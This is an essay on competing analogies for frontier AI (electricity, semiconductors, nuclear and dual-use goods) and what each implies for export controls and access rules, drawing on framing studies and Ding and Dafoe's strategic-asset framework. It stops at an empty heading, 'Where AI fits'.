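# Electricity, semiconductors or defence goods: competing analogies for frontier AI and what each implies for regulating access

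## Access to frontier AI and how arguments from analogy work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, then sell access to them around the world. In 2026 governments, especially the US government, began to decide who may use the newest ones. Few laws exist for this, so officials and their critics compare frontier AI to goods that states already regulate, chiefly electricity, semiconductors, arms and nuclear material. Each comparison implies a policy. Treating AI like electricity implies that everyone should have access at a fair price, while treating it like a missile implies that foreign buyers should need the government's permission.

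The choice matters because one model can serve people with opposite aims. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's account of the new US rules, describes how Anthropic handled Mythos 5, a model that reportedly found security flaws human researchers had missed for decades. Knowing about such flaws helps both the engineers who repair software and the criminals who break into it. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to a few dozen security vendors, large technology firms and the US government. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that by the summer the partner lists for Mythos and OpenAI's comparable model needed government approval. It also reports that in June the Commerce Department had already used export controls, which it had never before applied to a frontier model, to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models for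 some weeks.

Such borrowing is common well beyond Washington. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes debates that treat the same large models as a general-purpose technology for each sector's regulator to oversee, as critical infrastructure that needs testing before deployment, and as platforms subject to competition and consumer law. Chinese policy shifts between similar frames. American export law also sorts goods by type. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rulebook of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), leaves arms to the State Department and reactor equipment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while BIS covers most other goods. The analogy that prevails can therefore determine which officials decide, and by what procedure, before anyone has argued about a particular buyer.

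### Four kinds of access

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into development and deployment. During development, engineers design the model and train it, using chips to process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. During deployment, people use the finished model, and a company can run many copies of it at once. "Access" can refer to several points in this process.

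A customer who wants the chips themselves, which supply the compute (computing power) to train or run a model, can buy them or rent them in someone else's data centre. BIS used to advise that a firm renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the firm ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the agency's rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries.

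Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can run the model, alter it and keep it for good, and the developer cannot take it back. Developers of open-weight models offer the weights to everybody. A January 2025 US rule briefly placed a licence control on the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed the control.

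Most people have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and receive answers back. The provider can watch for misuse, limit what the model will do and close the account. Customers can't keep using the model after that because they have no copy of it.

Finally, a developer may let selected people see a model before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Early access mostly gives them time. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days with "covered frontier models" before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government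 Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmark tests. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot see where the US government sets the threshold for coverage. By contrast, RUSI points out that the European Union's AI Office takes its power to examine models from a published statute.

Developers also combine these arrangements. Under tiered access, different users get different versions of a model, or the same model at different times, depending on how much the developer trusts them.

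### Rivalry, excludability and marginal cost

Economists sort goods by a few properties that largely determine which rules can work. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich but not a radio broadcast. It is excludable if the supplier can keep people from using it. Its marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, or serving one more user, once the product exists. The kinds of access to frontier AI differ in all three properties.

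| Kind of access | Rival? | Excludable? | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes: a chip in one data centre is missing from another | Yes: chips are physical and few firms make them | High: somebody has to manufacture another chip |
| Weights | No: a copy leaves the original intact | Only while the file stays secret | Close to zero for the copy, though running it takes chips |
| Hosted model | Partly: each answer occupies chips for a while | Yes, account by account | Small but real: chip time and electricity |
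| Model before release | Partly: a head start is worth less as more people share it | Yes: the developer picks the users | The chip time, plus staff to support the testers |

A government can ration a rival good by quota, because a unit used by one buyer is unavailable to others. Licensing achieves little if the supplier cannot exclude unlicensed users. A low marginal cost strengthens the claim that everyone should have the good, since one more user takes little from anyone else.

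Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as non-rival goods that people can easily share, and conclude that hardware is a better point of control for governments. Their description fits a published or stolen file better than it fits hosted access, because a company that guards its weights can refuse any customer it identifies, and its chips can serve only so many customers at once. An argument that begins "AI is non-rival" or "AI is excludable" therefore can't be judged until it specifies the kind of access.

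### Export controls, licences and deemed exports

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign buyers only with a licence. In the United States, a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authorises a particular export or other regulated activity. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that exporters may use without applying if they meet stated conditions. Not every item covered by the regulations needs a licence. The requirement depends on further rules, such as those about the item, its destination and its user.

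Under US law, "export" covers both sending an item out of the country by any means and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. Release can happen through a document, a conversation or a look at the equipment. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a colleague on a work visa whose only citizenship is Indian, the law treats the conversation as an export to India. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to colleagues who have become US citizens or permanent residents.

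These definitions cover AI unevenly. Published information and software fall outside the regulations, which matters a good deal for open-weight models. The definitions also fit hosted access poorly, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. Unless an answer itself contains controlled technology, it is hard to say what has left the country. BIS reasoned similarly about rented chips when it advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

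### The form of the argument

People who compare AI with another good usually want to move a rule from one to the other. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Good A has property P.
2. Because of P, rule R works for A.
3. AI has P.
4. So R will work for AI.

In the general form of an argument from analogy, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things share some features, one of them has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. This form allows absurd inferences. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments, yet nobody infers from the flocking of white swans that congruent lines gather in groups. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred feature. According to the encyclopedia, her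 condition is too strict for science in general, since a strong correlation can support a good analogy before anyone knows the cause. The condition seems about right for policy, because a government adopts a rule to achieve a result and needs some idea of why the rule achieved it elsewhere.

Product liability cases show how the argument can succeed or fail. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the drinker had no chance to examine the contents. Here P is the user's inability to inspect the product, and R is the rule that a careless producer must pay. A later court extended the rule to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective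 crane. His case lacked P because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

Suppose a town wants to apply the rule to jam that parents sell at a school fair. Nobody can judge the safety of jam through the glass, so P is present. But perhaps liability made bottled drinks safe mainly because bottlers were large firms whose insurers sent inspectors. In that case R worked for a reason other than P, and a parent with no insurer will go on cooking as before. Or perhaps the rule would make any cook more careful, but parents who earn nothing from the sale would stop making jam rather than risk a lawsuit. The comparison is then right about P and R, but the rule still fails because volunteers make the jam, a further property that ginger beer lacks.

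An argument about AI can go wrong in the same ways. AI may lack P, R may have worked for a reason other than P, or AI may have a further property that defeats R. Each possibility requires different evidence. Whether AI has P is a technical question, and often the easiest to answer. Why R worked is a question about the history of another industry, and the answer is hard to prove. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works by researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some of those researchers concede this difficulty, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without its treaties to see what difference they made. No checklist guarantees that a regulator has thought of every property that could defeat R.

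A long list of differences between AI and another good does not by itself refute a comparison. Uranium is a physical material and model weights are a computer file, but that difference matters only if the nuclear rule in question depends on weighing the material. The purpose of the analogy also matters. Hatz found that writers often use the nuclear comparison without proposing to copy a nuclear rule. They take from it a vocabulary for rivalry between states, a warning about schemes that failed, or the confidence to propose something drastic. None of these uses needs a close likeness, and a warning may depend on the differences. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* argues that a metaphor cannot in some sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for metaphors themselves, but when somebody uses one to justify a licence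 or a price cap, the claim that the rule will work can be false.

### Three questions for any comparison

Governments that regulate access have three things to settle, and a comparison can be helpful on one and silent on the others.

Export rules for arms and chips specify in detail, country by country, who may buy across borders. The electricity analogy gives less guidance on this, because a utility's duty to serve normally stops at the edge of its service area.

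The electricity analogy raises the question of who within a country is entitled to service. Entitlement is stronger than permission: a household can demand a power connection, whereas a security researcher who wants the most capable version of a model can at present only apply for it. RUSI objects to tiered access because nobody has settled who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, or what recourse people have if they are refused.

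State control over an AI supplier can range from asking to see a model early to fixing prices, approving customers or taking a share of the company. The June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the Trump administration, argued in August 2026 that the White House was in practice running a licensing regime without authority from Congress. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports the view of Michael, a senior Pentagon official, that export law can also be used to control suppliers. If he is right, a rule about foreign buyers also gives the government power over the American company that sells to them.

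## Who compares AI with what, and whether the comparison changes opinions

People compared AI with electricity for years before anyone used the comparison to decide who should have access. In October 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicted in the magazine *Wired* that "everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize". He meant that firms would add cheap machine intelligence to their products as they had once added electric motors. Kelly expected customers to draw this intelligence from the internet like a common utility, and two or three large companies to dominate the supply. He proposed no rules for those companies.

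Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the idea its best-known form when he told an audience at Stanford's business school in January 2017 that AI is the new electricity. His point was again about spread. Electricity had changed almost every industry a century earlier, and Ng had trouble naming one that AI would not change. His argument did not involve prices or a duty to serve, which make an electricity company a regulated utility.

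Other comparisons of the late 2010s were about power. In May 2017 *The Economist* argued that data had replaced oil as the world's most valuable resource, and it called for new antitrust rules for the companies that held the most data. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and talk of an AI arms race became routine. The research centre GovAI (2019) surveyed Americans on the subject and concluded that people who warn of a US–China arms race have to explain the trade-offs between policies.

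The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, combined the economic and military comparisons. In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that no historical reference fitted AI comfortably, not even electricity, but it also quoted Thomas Edison on electricity. It proposed much more public spending on research. It also proposed controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China at least two generations behind, a policy that people associate with arms.

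Nuclear comparisons became prominent in 2023. In May, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most capable future systems would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Later that month Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded to AI pessimists with an essay that ranked AI alongside or above electricity and microchips and called its spread a moral obligation.

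Altman returned to the electricity comparison in March 2026, when he told an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock that OpenAI foresaw a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water" and people buy it on a meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he also hoped to make it "too cheap to meter". He borrowed that phrase from the energy industry and admitted that the promise had not quite worked out there.

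### Amodei and Huang on chips

By then the nuclear comparison had moved from models to the chips that run them. The Trump administration had just allowed Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, to sell its powerful H200 to Chinese customers. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Amodei called this "crazy" and likened it to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives the rest of his sentence, in which the seller boasts that Boeing made the casings. He seems to be mocking people who defend the sales by arguing that America gains whenever the world uses American products.

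Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has rejected the comparison between its chips and atomic bombs at least twice. On a podcast in April he called it "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", NDTV reported. According to dev.ua, he added that Nvidia was not enriching uranium and that China could eventually make such chips itself. At Stanford the following month, he said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that he recommends the chips to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

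A person could accept either of these objections without the other. In the remark about his family, he denies that chips are dangerous in the way bombs are, which concerns property P in the scheme set out earlier. The remark about China concerns rule R, since refusing to sell achieves less if the buyer can soon make the product at home.

The participants in this twelve-year argument were also describing different things. Ng meant machine intelligence in general, *The Economist* wrote about data, OpenAI's 2023 proposal covered systems that did not yet exist, and Amodei's remark at Davos was about physical processors. Kelly's common utility and Altman's metered service both referred to hosted access.

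### Fifty-five analogies and five stages of policy

Matthijs Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55 analogies for AI, sorted by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. They range from "stochastic parrot", which stresses mimicry without understanding, to a slave, a pollutant and a god. Electricity shares an entry with fire and the internal combustion engine, and Maas notes that this comparison leads officials to focus on use across many sectors and on how the gains are distributed. Nuclear weapons appear as the model of a strategic asset, associated with concerns about rivalry between states and proliferation. No entry compares AI with semiconductors. Maas does not count how often people use each analogy, so the list is weak evidence of their influence.

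For influence he turns to research on technology law, which suggests that metaphors matter at five stages of a technology's life.

1. **Invention.** Engineers and investors kept working on electric cars in the 2000s partly, some scholars argue, because people had begun to call the car a "computer on wheels".
2. **Research.** The idea that software code resembles legal text drew legal scholars into studying what code does to people.
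3. **The political agenda.** Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by describing the injuries vividly, and had less success with the phrase "killer robots".
4. **The making of policy.** Early debates about nanotechnology leaned on asbestos and genetically modified crops. Officials who call an AI system a "product" tend to reach for product-safety law, which pays little attention to how developers build the system.
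5. **Legislation and the courts.** Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders replied that a model resembles an art inspector who takes measurements, which would make training lawful or put it outside copyright altogether.

Maas's older examples concern the internet. He quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who observed that "information superhighway" implies infrastructure that the nation pays for and the federal government regulates. "Cyberspace" can suggest a new frontier, or another territory with property rules and state control. The US military adopted the territorial reading and for over a decade treated cyberspace as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. In Maas's account, this widened the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

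The history is suggestive, but it cannot show whether the metaphors shaped policy or policy goals shaped the choice of metaphor. Generals who already wanted a larger role had good reason to prefer a word that described the internet as a place to defend. The superhighway metaphor also fits the theory poorly, because the policy it implied did not follow. The US government handed the internet's main backbone to private companies in 1995, while politicians in Washington were still fond of the phrase.

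### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can separate the effect of a metaphor from the motives of the person who chose it. In the most influential one, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. The crime statistics were the same in both versions.

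The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools or a search for the causes. Among students who read about a beast, 74% leaned towards enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 students chose the metaphor, and nearly all the others chose the statistics.

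Further experiments, with adults recruited online, narrowed down the cause. Changing one word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a gap of 71% to 54%. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a neutral report produced no gap, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. When participants instead chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, the metaphor swayed them if it came at the start of the report but not at the end. The researchers thought this was because people fit later facts into the picture they are given at the start.

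Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted the result because the original experiments had no neutral version, so it was unclear whether either metaphor had changed people's opinions, or in which direction. They added one, "crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's preferences before they read the text. Some participants received a text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have extended the metaphor. The four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, found no effect of metaphor. The last had 1,026 participants so that it could detect a small effect. Reading about crime did push people towards enforcement, whichever wording the report used.

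*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) presents the original researchers' response to their critics, with new data. The dispute is largely about how to classify one of the five policies that participants could choose, neighbourhood watch programmes with more community outreach. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), earlier raters had placed it at 59, but new raters in 2014 placed it at 37. When the policy was counted as reform, combined data from the critics' largest experiment and a new one showed that 34.0% of participants who read about crime as a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read about it as a virus. Under the old scoring, the virus readers had chosen enforcement slightly more often. A further experiment left out the disputed policy and offered a choice between police patrols and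 better education. In that experiment, 61.0% of the beast readers and 53.4% of the virus readers chose patrols.

The rescoring is defensible, because the theory predicts that people will choose whatever policy they think fits the metaphor, and views of neighbourhood watch may have changed. But the earlier rating came from only 35 people, and the new results are only just statistically significant. The effect has also shrunk. In 2011 the researchers reported that a metaphor could divide people more than party did. In the 2015 experiment the metaphor made a difference of about 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22.

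A German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave a translated report to 115 students and graduates and concluded that the original result had replicated. But their main analysis excluded about a quarter of the answers because they mixed enforcement and reform equally. When the researchers scored these answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

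The broader literature suggests that metaphors have a small effect on political opinions. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 political experiments with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 crime study because it had no neutral version. Overall, the average answers of people who saw a metaphor and people who did not differed by 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, then about 53 times in 100 a randomly chosen person who saw the metaphor will lean further in its direction than one who did not, compared with 50 by chance.

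Experiments that changed only metaphorical words had an effect size (*d*) of 0.04, which is negligible in practice, while those that built a whole message around a comparison, such as an election described as a contest of strategy, had a *d* of 0.22. Effects were larger on what people believed than on what they favoured, and the researchers found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Journal articles reported somewhat larger effects than dissertations and conference papers, so the true effects may be smaller still. The slogan "AI is the new electricity" therefore probably changes few minds by itself, though a speech that develops the comparison in detail, covering the grid, the meter and households without power, might change a few more.

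### What the public and officials say about AI

Most Americans do not seem to think of AI in the terms that executives use. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a representative sample to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers. They grouped the answers with software, refined the groups by hand and ended up with 20 main metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Neither electricity nor a weapon is among the 20. The question was about how AI works, so it may have steered people away from comparisons about who should have it.

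Over the period, the share of metaphors that gave AI human qualities rose by 34%, as teachers, friends and assistants gained on computers and search engines. The metaphors also helped predict how much people trusted AI. Age, sex, race, use of AI and the date together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the feelings they expressed raised this to 21%. This is a correlation, and people's trust may well shape their choice of metaphor, since someone who already dislikes AI is more likely to call it a thief.

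The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, asked voters about the passage in which Andreessen ranks AI with electricity and microchips. Opinion was split, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The passage also calls the spread of AI a moral obligation, so the poll doesn't show which part people objected to.

Diffusion's *International AI Narratives Research* finds that civil servants talk about AI as a journey, with paths, progress and obstacles, while companies talk about a race. Legislators may hear the two as the same story, although only the companies have said where the finish line is. Campaigners and academics use many frames inconsistently. When they use the language of war, they seldom name an enemy, and the public tends to assume it is a foreign state. This makes a company's appeal to back the national champion sound sensible. Stone (2026), in *Narrative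 Frames*, objects that the race frame emphasises speed and obscures safety. He proposes a standard set of 49 frames for analysing such texts, because researchers who invent their own categories cannot compare their results.

Few experiments have tested how framing affects opinions about AI. In a national survey experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Americans who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as Pandora's box. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. The good news lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption, while the bad news raised support for regulation. Both studies show that opinion about AI can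 change, but neither tested the electricity analogy against the weapons analogy. The environmental messages also gave people reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of their effect came from the framing.

Organisations that want to influence policy now test their wording in advance. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes two rounds of 50 interviews with members of the American public, in 2022 and 2024, to try out ways of talking about AI. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that only one of the frames it tested for AI regulation, reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the Green Party and the right-wing Reform UK. That frame is about who owns AI and does not compare it with anything.

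### Whether interest explains the choice

If speakers choose comparisons deliberately, a listener may suspect that they choose the ones that profit them. The table below lists what each speaker sells and the rule that their comparison favours.

| Speaker | What the speaker sells | Comparison | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Access to OpenAI's models | Nuclear technology | International inspection of the most capable systems |
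| Andreessen, 2023 | Stakes in technology companies | Electricity and microchips | Rapid spread with few restraints |
| Amodei, 2026 | Access to Anthropic's models | Chips as nuclear weapons | No advanced chips for China |
| Altman, 2026 | Access to OpenAI's models | Metered electricity or water | Fast construction of data centres |
| Huang, 2026 | Chips | Chips as everyday goods | Sale to almost anyone |

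Critics have accused most of these executives of self-interest. In his commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Huang cares only about selling Nvidia's chips to China and treats whatever is good for Nvidia as good for America. Gizmodo reads Altman's remark as a hint that the government should subsidise AI as it does other utilities. It recalls that OpenAI's finance chief had earlier talked of a federal "backstop" for the company's data centres, a suggestion OpenAI later withdrew. Amodei gains if Chinese competitors lack chips. Some in the industry go further and accuse him of wanting to control the whole industry because he trusts only himself to build AI safely. Fortune (2025) reports that he called this "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. He said he wants the benefits of AI to arrive soon because his father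 died of a disease that became far more curable within a few years.

In his remark about the meter, Altman borrowed only one feature of electricity companies. They usually also need a regulator's approval for their prices and must connect every household in their area. Proposals to treat AI companies as public utilities start from these obligations.

Self-interest, though, explains the record only loosely. Altman was selling much the same thing in 2023 and 2026, yet he went from calling for nuclear-style inspections to comparing AI with metered electricity. Self-interest could explain either comparison, since inspections would burden smaller rivals and cheap public finance would help to build data centres, but it does not predict which one he would choose. Amodei's remark could also have harmed his own interests. As eWeek points out, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced two months earlier that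 they planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so he was criticising one of his own backers.

People's beliefs may also influence which jobs they take. Those who think AI is dangerous may found companies that stress safety, and those who think computing should spread everywhere may go into selling chips. Their comparisons would then match their interests even if all of them were sincere.

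Proving that someone makes a claim for profit would not show that the claim is false, though critics usually reason this way. Huang's claim that China can eventually make its own chips is true or false whatever Nvidia earns, and analysts with no stake can examine Chinese factories. The same applies to Amodei's claim, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that America is many years ahead in chipmaking. People with a stake also tend to know the subject, and few outsiders understand the chip market as well as Huang does.

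A speaker's financial interest matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. When a developer says its unreleased model is too dangerous for general sale, almost nobody else can check the claim, so a financial motive is a reason to ask for outside testing. A financial motive is also a reason to look for what the speaker omitted. Huang's billion users mostly own consumer products, but Amodei was objecting to the sale of data-centre processors to a rival state, so the example of Huang's family does little to answer him.

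Governments also have a stake in these comparisons. SiliconANGLE reports that the US government is to receive 25% of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales in China in return for allowing them. Stopping the sales would therefore mean giving up public income. The charge also suggests that the administration gave little weight to the nuclear comparison in this case, since a government that believed it was arming an enemy would be unlikely to allow the sales for a share of the revenue.

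## Strategic goods, general-purpose technologies and dual-use goods

Amodei likened advanced chips to nuclear weapons, and Huang likened them to things he would recommend to his family. Most goods that worry governments fall between the two. Officials and scholars call these goods strategic, general-purpose or dual-use. People who talk about AI often use the terms interchangeably, although each supports a different rule about access.

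A strategic good is one whose supply affects national power in ways that firms will not manage well alone. Calling a good strategic implies that the state should act but does not specify how. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads to most sectors and yields its benefits through changes that people make around it, which is a reason to distribute it as widely as possible. A dual-use good has civilian and military uses. Governments normally let firms sell such goods freely but require licences to export some of them.

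The three classes overlap but are distinct. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe observe in *Engines of Power* (2021) that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but not every dual-use good is general-purpose. Aircraft, for example, serve both airlines and air forces but do only a few kinds of work. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), they separate military goods from strategic ones. American infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy such a gun, so it needs no attention from the top of government. Stealth fighters are strategic but have no civilian use. Electricity is still general-purpose, but by their rough dating it was highly strategic for the great powers only from 1890 to 1920.

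### Importance, externality and nationalization

Ding and Dafoe express their idea of a strategic asset as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is a good's usefulness to the economy or the armed forces, so freight transport is more important than high fashion. An externality here is an effect on the nation that a firm or a single branch of the military leaves out of its decisions. A company that pays for basic research, for example, captures only part of the benefit, so it does too little research. Nationalization, which does not refer to state ownership, is the degree to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals. Discoveries in basic medicine soon help patients everywhere, so they score low on nationalization.

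Ding and Dafoe illustrate the formula with ones and zeros, though they treat all three factors as matters of degree. The invented scores below, from 0 to 1, show why multiplying the factors matters.

| Good | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| New brewing method | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
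| Basic medical research | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Aircraft engines | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Multiplying the scores leaves only aircraft engines as strategic, because one factor near zero is enough to rule a good out. Averaging them would make all four goods look fairly strategic. If firms and armies already give machine guns enough attention, the government has nothing to correct, however much soldiers need them. If brewing hardly affects national power, the government can ignore brewers' mistakes. Medical research may still deserve public money, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, but it gives no country an edge over another.

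Nobody has a unit for externality, so the formula is more useful for ruling goods out than for ranking those that remain. It also does not measure danger. Even nuclear weapons may score low, because states have already taken their wider effects into account. A company that sells a model for finding security flaws does not pay for the break-ins that criminals commit with it, so the externality is high. But if the criminals attack every country alike, nationalization is low. A government could still reasonably require a licence for such a model, for public safety rather than for advantage over a rival.

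### Why firms neglect strategic goods

Ding and Dafoe describe three "strategic logics", or reasons why firms and individual military services may mismanage a good. Each suggests a different remedy.

The cumulative logic applies where early leaders pull further ahead because experience, scale or an established network makes each new step cheaper. High entry costs discourage investors from backing newcomers. Stealth fighters are among Ding and Dafoe's examples. Much of the knowledge needed to build one lies in the habits of large organisations, so a rival could not get it by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers. The remedy is to support a producer through the expensive early years and then let it sell widely, since sales pay for the next round of development.

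Under the infrastructure logic, a good makes many other activities more productive, but its producer cannot charge for all those gains and so invests too little. Examples include railways and electricity from 1890 to 1920. The same problem occurs inside armed forces. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and told the air force nothing. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected approaching British bombers, but no fighters took off to meet them. The remedies under the infrastructure logic are public investment, common standards and training.

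The dependency logic concerns goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, which an adversary could cut off. Individual buyers consider their own orders but not the harm a cut-off would do to the country. Ding and Dafoe list integrated circuits since 1980 and nitrates in the First World War as examples. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, but Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply and the British navy could block shipments. A dependent country can look for other suppliers, build up stocks or invent a substitute, as Germany did with synthetic nitrogen. A country that controls the supply can use this dependence as a weapon, for example through export controls.

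Only this last use of the dependency logic favours refusing customers. Support for a leading producer usually means helping it sell more, and the infrastructure remedies all widen use. So even if AI is strategic, it does not follow that governments should restrict who gets it.

The logics can also conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether the British navy should burn oil instead of coal. Oil would make ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. Oil fits all three logics strongly, and Ding and Dafoe think chips do too. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) go further and argue that oil is a better guide than nuclear technology to policy on both chips and AI.

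### American lists of critical technologies in the 1980s

In the late 1980s Washington feared that Japan would overtake the United States in technology, much as it now fears China. Government offices, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe studied this period to identify goods that officials had wrongly treated as strategic and strategic goods they had missed.

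The label "high-tech" has led to many mistakes. In 1986 the US Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and new councils and commissions followed. But the department had counted makers of weighing scales and cash registers as high-tech. Counting by product instead of by industry changed a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus.

Also in 1986, the government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated five years of limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Firms in many places made standard machine tools, and new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan, but the limits held these suppliers back too. American dependence on Japan mattered only for a few specialised machines, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated imports.

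The Pentagon judged technologies by their value to weapons and overlooked Avtex, an American maker of textile fibres. In November 1988 Avtex announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre that missile and rocket makers needed, and their supplies would have run out before anyone could approve a replacement. Officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

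Software was suited to the infrastructure remedy. Programmers of American weapons were using some 400 languages and variants, and the Pentagon tried to replace them with a common language, Ada. The office in charge never had more than $7 million a year, and the air force sent nobody to a conference on shared standards. One Pentagon executive later admitted that adopting any existing language would have worked better than creating a new one.

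Policymakers did get some decisions right, such as protecting supercomputers more actively than steel. Experience with one generation of supercomputers helped a firm build the next, whereas steel technology had become standard. Ding and Dafoe judge these decisions by their own formula, so the history illustrates the formula but cannot test it. They also concede that Japan's later economic troubles removed the threat in machine tools, regardless of what Washington had done.

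The case is most useful for showing the risk of defining a category too broadly. The policy made sense only for certain grinders, not for "machine tools" in general, and "AI" is an even broader category.

### Where AI fits

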